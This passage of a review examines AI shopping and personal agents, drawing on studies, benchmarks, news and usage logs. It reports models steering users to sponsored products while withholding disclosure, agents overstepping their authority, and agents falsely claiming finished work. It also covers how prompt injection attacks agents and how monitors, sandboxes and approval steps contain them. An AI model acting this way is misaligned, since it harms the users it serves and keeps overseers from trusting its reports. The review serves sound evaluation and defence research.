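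They also accepted the first offer that arrived 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues think this helps explain the harm from longer lists, since contacting more unsuitable businesses makes it more likely that an unsuitable one replies first. The order of the search results hardly affected the stronger models, though GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had clear position biases in the mock shop, so the bias seems to depend on how the market presents its offers. In this market, a restaurant would gain more from a faster reply than from a better menu or a paid place in the results.

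False claims in a restaurant's description, such as invented awards or 50,000 satisfied customers, had little effect on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two smaller open models paid more to the restaurants that made such claims.

A seller's agent can also learn about the buyer during the conversation. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an agent shop for headphones on behalf of invented buyers whose spending limits ranged from $50 to $500. In half of the 720 trials, the agent received only a description of the buyer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants something reliable. In the other half, it received the exact limit, with strict instructions to keep it secret. Another language model then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

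With the description, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the true limit, compared with only 21 cents with the secret number. An agent acting for a consultant asks the questions a consultant would ask, and these reveal more about the limit than the agent's refusal to name a figure does. Even after the researchers removed every mention of occupation and lifestyle from the transcripts, the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. Alavi and Nozari conclude that no instruction to the agent can prevent this leak, because the user supplied the description so that the agent would act on it.

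That conclusion is plausible, but the shoppers didn't exist, and the researchers wrote each description to suggest a certain budget. The result may partly show that two language models share a stereotype of what consultants spend. A real consultant with three children and a mortgage might have a limit of $80. A seller who acted on the estimate would then lose the sale, while one with better data could charge more. The study didn't test whether sellers raise their prices.

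In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed human volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and with what style of negotiation. Each volunteer then got a Claude agent that traded with the others' agents. The agents traded in four parallel channels, two of which ran entirely on Opus, one of Anthropic's stronger models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with stronger models got better deals, and those who got worse deals didn't notice.

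### An assistant with a sponsor

In all of these experiments, the agent worked for the buyer. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), written soon after OpenAI began placing advertisements in ChatGPT, examines what a model does when the company running it wants to sell something. The assistant in the study recommends flights, and hidden instructions from the company suggest, but do not require, that it favour certain airlines that pay commission. In the basic test, two flights are suitable, and the sponsored one costs nearly twice as much as the other.

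Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time when details in the request implied a well-paid occupation and 48.6% when they implied a disadvantaged user. This makes the leak Alavi and Nozari describe more troubling, because a description that helps an agent choose well can also indicate that its user can afford to be overcharged.

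When users asked for a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The models rarely lied about facts such as flight times, but more often left information out. GPT-5.1 did not mention the sponsorship in 89% of the relevant trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98%, so a model that seldom promotes the sponsor's flight may still not disclose the sponsorship when it does. In a test with a service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory loan, GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time.

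The instruction was only a suggestion, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying. This weakens the objection a company could raise, that the models were following instructions as it would expect an employee to do. In terms of the ranking rule, one mild sentence was enough to make most models give merchants' fees a large weight. The size of that weight varied between models, which shows that developers have some control over it.

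Users can also reduce sponsored recommendations themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test with ten open models and two from OpenAI. Adding a request of roughly twenty words for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53.0% to zero in OpenAI's. Perhaps a model is less likely to recommend a flight at double the price directly beneath a table showing both prices. The request doesn't limit recommendations of harmful products, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and it only helps people who suspect that they need it. They also report that three unnoticed errors in their own software had each shifted a result by tens of percentage points, which is a good reason to be cautious about any single rate in this field.

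Users are unlikely to notice from the quality of a chatbot's answers that it is advertising to them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a chatbot to work advertisements into its replies lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

### People advised by a paid assistant

None of this shows what people do with the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on that question, with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive afterwards. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top without labelling them. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2,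 Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b.

The chatbot had one of four sets of instructions. It either showed a sponsored book first and described it neutrally, or tried to persuade the person to take it. In one version of the persuasion, people received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label. In another, the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing. Each of the five groups had about 400 people.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
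|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Search placement didn't measurably raise that rate, and moving the same placement into a chat made no significant difference. A chatbot told to persuade users nearly tripled the rate. The five models didn't differ significantly from one another, which is surprising because the models in the flight test differed widely. The instructions probably explain this, because Wu and colleagues only hinted at what the company wanted, while Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade.

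Compared with a random choice, search placement adds 2.4 sponsored sales per 100 buyers and persuasion adds 41.2. If a publisher makes $2 on each book, the extra sales are worth about 5 cents and 82 cents per buyer, respectively, to the sponsors as a group. The true effect of search placement might be zero, and people spending their own money could be harder to persuade. Still, if even a fraction of this difference holds in real shops, a sponsor would pay far more for the assistant's persuasion than for search placement.

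The researchers asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The detection score is the share of the books a person named that really were sponsored, and someone who noticed nothing scores zero. In the group that faced open persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting, so the difficulty was in suspecting bias in the first place.

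In the transcripts, the chatbots praised sponsored books, tailored the praise to the reader, and wrote on average 67 more words about them than about the others. But the tactics most closely associated with selling sponsored books were attaching small warnings to the unsponsored ones or describing them flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves during each conversation, so the association doesn't prove that the warnings caused the sales, although it fits the omissions that Wu and colleagues found. The chatbots rarely made up claims, which a reader could have checked, but readers have no easy way to check whether a dull description is fair.

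After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, since people who had merely given in to the chatbot should have been quick to take the money. When the researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. People who had seen labels all along changed their minds as often as the rest.

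The keep-or-cash test is a weak measure of harm. About two thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most of them can't have wanted their choice very much in any condition. The sponsored book also came from the five closest matches to the chatbot's search, in a catalogue drawn from readers' lists of the decade's best books. Steering someone from one well-liked novel to another probably does them little harm. A provider that sold its recommendations to the highest bidder could promote something much worse. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the broader point that a model's choice of product in shopping-agent experiments does not measure how much a person benefits from it.

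### Why a label seems to work on software and not on people

The "Sponsored" tag made all three models in the mock shop less likely to buy the tagged product. Among the e-book readers, 61.2% chose a sponsored book without the label and warning and 55.5% did with both, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest but don't establish that labels influence software and not people.

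The comparison changes when the effects are measured as odds. A share of 61.2% is odds of 1.58 to 1, and 55.5% is 1.25 to 1, so the label and warning cut the odds by about 21%. In the mock shop, the tag cut them by 13% for Claude Sonnet 4, 22% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The estimate for people is much less certain, and the two experiments differ in almost everything else, but the results give no reason to think that people respond less to the word than software does.

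The main difference is that nobody argued for the sponsored product in the mock shop, where the label tipped the agent slightly against it. The human readers had an assistant that spoke well of the sponsored book and coolly of the others, which multiplied the odds of choosing that book by more than four compared with simply showing it first. The label reduced the odds by only a fifth, so readers were still far more likely than chance to pick the sponsored book.

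This matters for disclosure rules. A label on a shop's listing would still have some effect when an agent does the shopping, because the agent reads it. Labelling the assistant's own advice has little effect, at least in this experiment. When the provider influences the agent through a sentence in its hidden instructions, there may be no label for either the agent or its user to read.

### What mock shops and a free e-book leave out

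Real delegation differs from the mock shop in several ways that could change the results. The shop's agent saw a single screen, with no product pages or full reviews to read, and shopped for a typical person. An agent with access to someone's email could see that they returned their last pair of headphones because they pinched, and that fact might outweigh any badge. Several sellers would also respond at the same time. Bad choices in the mock shop had no consequences for anyone, so the experiments can measure how often a tag changes a purchase but not whether the buyer regrets it.

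In the e-book experiment, real people make a real choice with an AI's help, so the experiment can't show how far a sponsor could sway an agent that makes the choice itself. The flight experiment comes closer to delegation because a model weighs a sponsor's interest against a traveller's, but the model only recommends a flight, and no real traveller is involved.

The missing experiment would give people agents that buy with the users' own money, attach a hidden sponsor to half of the agents, and ask everyone some weeks later what they had paid and whether they would buy the same things again. It would also need to cover more than one purchase, because Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated dealings could build trust, which would make steering easier, or make people more suspicious. Suspicion may take a long time to develop when the goods are cheap and bought regularly. If an agent spends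 $2 too much on detergent every month, its user loses $24 a year, but each receipt looks ordinary.

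## Tests of agents' conduct and security

The agents in the shopping experiments could do little except recommend or buy products. A personal agent with access to someone's mail, files and bank card can also do things nobody asked for, give a false account of what it has done, or follow orders from a stranger. Researchers test for these failures by giving agents wide access to invented accounts or to real accounts set up for the purpose.

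### Going beyond the request

Suppose a user asks an agent which emails they could archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, count this as a failure because the user asked only for suggestions. Many other safety tests would pass the agent because the user lost nothing of value.

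Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks in areas such as travel, shopping and finance, developed from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't cover. The simulated apps allow those actions, so the test shows whether an agent with access stays within its authority. Each task also pressures the agent, for example through an old note in its memory or a message from someone else. The agent can contact a simulated user, who answers questions but never mentions the limits unless asked.

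Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, and overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness, so the choice of model makes a large difference. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. The agents overstepped only slightly less often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9% of runs) than when it wouldn't (20.8%).

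An agent on an ordinary errand probably oversteps less often than in these tests, because the researchers based the tasks on known failures and designed them to be tempting. But the grader counts only the actions on its list, so it misses any other ways an agent oversteps.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, since a more careful model may both ask more and overstep less. Fourteen percent is also a high rate for agents that consulted the user. An agent can, for example, ask about a flight and then cancel a meeting without asking.

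*DelegationBench* (2026) reports that models ask for permission less often when acting than their own judgments suggest they should. An agent may correctly answer that cancelling a booking needs the user's consent and then cancel one without it. Developers therefore can't find out how often an agent will ask for permission by questioning it about its intentions.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures the same failure in programming agents and points out that if the instruction states what the agent may touch, the test mostly shows whether the agent can follow that sentence. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, the benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products. Removing the statement of scope raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. Products that let the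 agent continue without asking also had substantially higher rates than OpenHands, which asks first.

If the zero found in programming also holds for errands, adding a sentence such as "Don't contact anyone and don't cancel anything" may prevent a good deal of trouble. But the Denver traveller who types "keep it cheap" hasn't added that sentence, and may not think of it until something goes wrong.

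### Twenty researchers and six agents

Benchmarks can test only the kinds of overreach their designers thought of. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead set up six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had a cloud machine with unrestricted use of its command line, memory that lasted between conversations, an email account and access to a group chat. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

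A researcher sent a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole mail setup, asked her to confirm, and went ahead, although she had no right to approve the reset. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the account on the mail provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the agent's mail software by hand.

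Outsiders got a lot of private information from the agents. One agent, Ash, gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and later the text of nine of them. Another agent refused to give out a social security number from its owner's mail, but when an outsider asked for the complete email, it forwarded it with the number included. It seems to have recognised the request for the number as sensitive without checking what the email contained.

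The agents also resisted some attempts to misuse them, such as a request to help fake the sender of an email. They seldom started work on their own and readily asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Faults in OpenClaw's scheduler may partly explain this. Most of the harm came from agents being too obliging to whoever was talking to them.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen. One clear case shows that a weakness exists, but twenty people looking for weaknesses will find more than an ordinary owner would. The software was also at an early stage, and the researchers did not restrict the agents' tools.

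There is less evidence on whether agents report truthfully than on whether they overreach. In several of the case studies, an agent said it had finished a job when the state of the machine showed otherwise. Developers have found similar behaviour in their own tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in June 2026, describes Sol fabricating results, according to the security company NeuralTrust. Neither source gives a rate that applies to personal agents. Even a low rate would matter, because a false report hides other failures. If an agent falsely says it has filed the claim for the $300 television refund, the user may not find out until the shop's deadline has passed.

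### Prompt injection

The outsiders in *Agents of Chaos* talked to the agents directly. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means planting text in a page or message that an agent will read and hoping the agent treats it as an instruction.

Conventional software mostly keeps its instructions apart from the data it processes, so an ordinary mail program doesn't act on instructions written in an email. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one long text. Developers label the parts and train the model to follow instructions only from some of them. This training gives the model a strong tendency to do so, but it can still fail. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

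A personal agent can hardly avoid exposure to malicious instructions, since it has to read mail and web pages and anyone can send an email. How much damage an attack can do depends on what the agent can access. OpenAI gives the example of an email that misleads an agent into looking for the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. A chatbot with no connected accounts could not retrieve those statements.

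Published success rates for attacks usually refer to a single attempt, but attackers can try again and need only one success. The pass@k formula, which gives the chance of at least one success in several independent attempts, therefore applies to attacks too.

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
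| 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

OpenAI describes an email attack from 2025 that worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. At that rate, someone who made the same request on three days, with a malicious email waiting each time, would have had a one in eight chance of avoiding all three attacks.

In practice, repeated attacks aren't independent. A model that ignores a message once will probably ignore an identical copy, but an attacker can reword it after each failure or spread attempts over many people. If 100,000 agents read a page whose planted text works 0.1% of the time, the attack will succeed against about 100 of them.

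TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks succeeded when testers delivered them directly, but more did when they arrived through tools and outside content. According to NeuralTrust, the system card gives GPT-5.6 Sol robustness scores of 1.000 for connectors (ready-made links to apps) and 0.910 for function calls (tools that developers define themselves). If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about 9 in 100 succeeded on function calls (the bottom row of the table).

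Attacks may sometimes succeed even against a model with a perfect score. If a test contains 300 independent attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because attacks that work 1% of the time would all fail in about 5% of such tests. Sol is older than the model behind Dots, so its scores are only a rough guide to that product.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports overall attack success rates for six systems, ranging from 16% for the variant MaxClaw to 55% for the variant QClaw, with OpenClaw itself at 19%. The attacks included many methods besides prompt injection. They succeeded most often in the early stages, such as finding out what was on the machine, and less often when the aim was to steal or destroy something.

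Injection attacks can have lasting effects on agents with a long memory. OpenClaw keeps notes and operating instructions in files that the agent can edit, so one successful injection can change how the agent behaves in every later session. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tests a simple defence, an instruction of a few sentences that tells the agent to show the user any lasting change and wait for approval before saving it. In four sets of results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks succeeded between 68% and 97% of the time without the instruction, and between 0% and 17% with it. The defence still depends on the model following the instruction while an attacker tries to mislead it, and on the user noticing what is wrong with a proposed change.

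In AuthorizationBench, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of comparable runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction. A defence that looks only for attacks would therefore miss the more common kind of overreach. Developers have trained models to be suspicious of planted instructions, but have perhaps done less about well-meant notes that make an extra step seem helpful.

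### What the safeguards in Muse and Dots prevent

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the system should limit the damage even when an attacker has misled the agent. OpenAI's example of the email requesting bank statements helps show what each safeguard would do.

Each Muse user has a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centre that holds their agent, files and connected accounts. An attacker who takes over one person's agent with a malicious email can't use it to reach anyone else's data. But the separation doesn't protect the person who received the email, because their agent can already read the bank statements in their mailbox.

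Muse runs in an isolated compartment within the virtual machine, and the services that guard it run outside that compartment. An attacker who gained full control of the compartment would not automatically control the rest of the machine, so they couldn't simply switch those services off. One of the services uses separate models to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. It may identify the email as an injection, though it can be wrong, as the main model can.

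The machine also isn't fully private from Meta. Axios reports that, by default, Meta can use the queries sent to its models, though users can turn this off. Meta planned to release a version by the end of 2026 that would prevent it from seeing inside the user's workspace.

According to Mathrubhumi, Muse is given substitute tokens and never sees real passwords, which stay in encrypted storage. The attacker therefore can't trick Muse into revealing the user's bank password, which would remain valuable long after the attack. But Muse can still use any account the user has connected, and this attack only requires reading and sending mail. Single-use card numbers have a similar limit, because the agent can still buy the wrong thing with one even though a thief can't reuse it.

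Sentinel is the safeguard most likely to stop the bank statements from leaving. It is a second agent that runs on the same machine as Muse and controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. SiliconANGLE explains that Sentinel first looks for an existing policy that covers the action and asks the user if it finds none. According to *Meta Muse* (Foroudian, 2026), actions such as sending email and making purchases can require approval.

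The separation is valuable because Muse can't override Sentinel. In the test of lasting changes to OpenClaw's files, by contrast, the agent itself had to remember to ask. Sentinel's weakness is that it has to judge whether the user wants an action. An email sending bank statements to an unknown address should look suspicious, but one asking the sister in Denver to move the dinner looks like ordinary mail, and a broad policy might let it through. Sentinel also seems less suited to catching damage inside the virtual machine, such as Muse overwriting the only copy of a file, because nothing leaves the machine.

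These protections are software and can have faults. In September, Meta added clearer warnings to Muse after an outside researcher reported a security flaw, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Two months later, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats. Meta pays outsiders who report such problems up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user and up to $300,000 for other valid reports. The size of these payments suggests that Meta expects successful attacks to be rare but possible.

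OpenAI relies more visibly on approval. The confirmation screen in ChatGPT Wallet prevents a dot from paying an attacker without the user's knowledge, and it should let the user catch most wrong amounts. It wouldn't have protected the bank statements, because that case involves no purchase, and like other approval steps it does little to address divided loyalty.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 Operator, an earlier agent that worked in a browser, lists a monitor that paused the agent when something on the screen looked like a prompt injection. OpenAI also required users to watch the agent on risky sites such as email, which they can't do if an agent answers email overnight. In December, OpenAI gave Dots an activity view where users can monitor background work and stop or redirect it, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). This helps when a task goes wrong slowly, for example when an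 agent contacts one hotel after another, but an email to the wrong person will have been sent before the user opens the view.

### Whether people read what they approve

As a final safeguard, both companies' agents ask the user about at least some actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people answer such questions. In the study, 113 participants without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, of which 11 were part of the job and seven went beyond it.

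One group approved or rejected each action. For another, a language model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Such rules seem a sensible alternative to constant questions, because people can think about them calmly.

Rules gave people the least protection. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. Rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent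 setting them up.

Yan's figures also give a rough estimate of the share of unwanted actions each group let through. The 140 rules came from 35 people, who faced 245 unwanted actions in total, so about 60% of those actions went ahead. The differences between groups imply about 40% for people who judged every action and 46% for the automatic reviewer.

Under the asking rule, asking the user about the $300 Denver hotel room was worthwhile if the user noticed more than one problem in six. People who judged every action in Yan's study caught about six in ten, so approval steps look worthwhile. But these people may have been more careful than usual, because they were taking part in a study about permissions, had just practised on examples, and saw only 18 requests. On the other hand, their own mail and money weren't at stake, which could have made them less careful. Some may also have approved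 an extra action because they thought it useful, rather than because they failed to read the request.

Users' oversight of agents probably weakens with long-term use. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic still concluded that user approval was too fallible to rely on. It introduced an automatic mode for Claude Code that handles safer approvals, and put most of its effort into limiting what an agent can do, through measures such as virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic.

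For Muse, this means that Sentinel protects users best when it makes the right decision without asking them. An unwanted action that it refers to the user still has perhaps a 40% chance of going ahead, and that chance may rise over months of daily use.

### Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Astra

The need for safeguards also depends on how developers train the model. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a more capable model that it planned to bring to paying Muse users first. MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, as saying that real tasks involve roadblocks, and that Meta trained the model to "try other approaches instead of stalling" or checking back with the user. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls this ability Active Focus and says that the model asks for clarification when it needs to and checks in before important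 actions. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta also recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions.

There is a good case for agents that persist when they meet an obstacle. An agent that stops whenever a web page fails to load is of little use, and each needless question makes the user less attentive to the next. But some obstacles are limits that someone set on purpose, and these can be hard for an agent to distinguish from technical faults. If a clinic's website won't release test results without the patient's login, a persistent agent might search old emails for the password, which could please the user or appall them.

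NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials, and that OpenAI attributed the increase to the model's greater persistence. In one configuration, Sol still had the lowest rate of unauthorised actions of the models tested in AuthorizationBench.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason was that the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model also had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI launched its Dots agent the next day on the older GPT-6 Astra, which its executives described as much better aligned.

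Meta described a training goal, while OpenAI decided not to release a model after testing it. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol with a known tendency to overstep, so calling Meta reckless and OpenAI cautious on this evidence would be too simple. The two problems also need different remedies. Sentinel can block some of an overly persistent model's unauthorised actions because it examines what the agent is trying to do. It has no obvious way to catch an agent that falsely tells its user that it has cancelled a subscription, since that statement goes only to the user. Withholding the model is a much surer protection against that failure.

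Muse Wonder may well be both persistent and careful, but this depends on whether it treats an action as important when its user would. *DelegationBench* gives some reason for doubt, since the models it tested asked less often in practice than they judged they should. Meta offers Muse Wonder to developers through a paid interface, and Zhang and colleagues have released their 286 tasks, so outside researchers could measure how often the model oversteps.

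## Usage records and surveys: what people hand over

AuthorizationBench gives agents tasks that encourage them to exceed their authority, so it can't show how often people hand over such tasks in ordinary life. Providers' logs of requests and actions are better evidence. The largest studies of these logs come from the companies that sell the agents, because few others can see the data.

### What people asked a browser agent to do

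*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examines Comet, a Perplexity web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and send email. Perplexity employed five of the six authors. They had records of millions of desktop users and hundreds of millions of queries from 9 July to 22 October 2025. To see what people wanted from the agent, they used software to classify all the requests made to it by a random sample of 100,000 agent users. A request counted only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in a connected app, which excluded plain web searches.

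Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of the requests. Learning and research accounted for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. Personal use made up 55% of the requests, work 30% and education 16%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4%. Perplexity had opened Comet to university students in September, as term began, so homework probably makes up a smaller share of requests to other agents.

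People asked the agent to research products more often than to buy them. Searching for products came up in 6.4% of requests and summarising product information in 5.2%. Buying goods was not among the ten most common tasks, and the tenth appeared in 3.3% of requests, so at most about one request in 30 involved buying goods. This looks more like assistance than delegation, although people who buy whatever the agent recommends have delegated the choice, and the purchase figures don't include them.

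Yang and colleagues also report that people with access from launch day made, on average, nine times as many agent requests as people who got access on 2 October, when Comet opened to everyone. They link this to the usual enthusiasm of early adopters. But the launch group had up to 15 weeks to make requests, while the October group had less than three. Per day of access, the launch group's average was less than double the October group's.

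A log of requests doesn't show whether the agent did the job. Some of the requests may not have called for an agent, since about one in ten of those that Comet's software picks out for browser control are picked out by mistake. Users may also split a job into pieces and hand over only some of them, as Yang and colleagues point out. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents, found that researchers across the field know roughly which subjects people bring to agents, mostly on American platforms, but have little evidence on how often agents change something rather than only read or analyse.

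### How long agents work alone, and who steps in

Comet's logs are a poor source on how people supervise agents. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet carries on by itself once a task has started, whereas ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, asks for approval before sensitive operations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a better source. It uses sessions from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from software that customers built on Anthropic's models.

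The median turn of unattended work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat. Because this length didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious projects help explain the rise, and that people give agents less independence than the agents could handle.

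People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

This is plausible for programmers, who can test code as it appears, but the users with 750 sessions are an unusual group. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so users who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Anyone who disliked giving the agent so much freedom had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Users also can't interrupt a personal agent that works while they sleep.

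In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or to get approval (11%). Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may still ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

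Of the million tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, a figure that Anthropic treats as an upper limit. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Because that rate is per action, an agent that made 50 calls per task would take about two irreversible actions in every five tasks. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times. A personal agent that writes to hotels and insurers probably has a much higher share of irreversible calls.

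*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming and work agent, to compare individual subscribers, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. Individuals vary widely and have often done little to fit Codex into their daily work. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and share tips with one another, so the study treats them as an indication of what agent use may look like once such obstacles are gone. But they also chose to work at an AI company, and a household with an agent and no spending limit might behave quite differently.

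### How many people use Muse

News reports give several counts of Muse's users and do not always distinguish between them. Meta gave its own figures on an earnings call on 21 October, covered by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* and by CNA in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports internal data on weekly use. Download figures come from Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, from Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), and from EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), which relays estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower.

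| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 October | Over 5 million | Downloads | Hutchinson |
| About 1 October | Over 4 million | People who use Muse in some way in a week | The Information |
| About 1 October | Over 3 million | People who give Muse at least one prompt in a week | The Information |
| About 18 October | 10.2 million | Downloads in the United States (estimate) | EconoTimes |
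| 21 October | Over 10 million | Agents set up by people in the US and Canada | Osmonbekov, CNA |
| 21 October | One quarter of adopters | People who use Muse daily | Osmonbekov |
| 18 November | Over 10 million | Downloads since launch | Reuters |

Download counts include people who never open the app and miss those who use Muse only inside WhatsApp. The November figure is a minimum, so growth may have continued after October. A quarter of 10 million is about 2.5 million daily users, a lot for a six-week-old product.

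The weekly figures for early October differ by about a million people. Some of those people may only have read what Muse sent them, which could count as real use of an agent that works unprompted.

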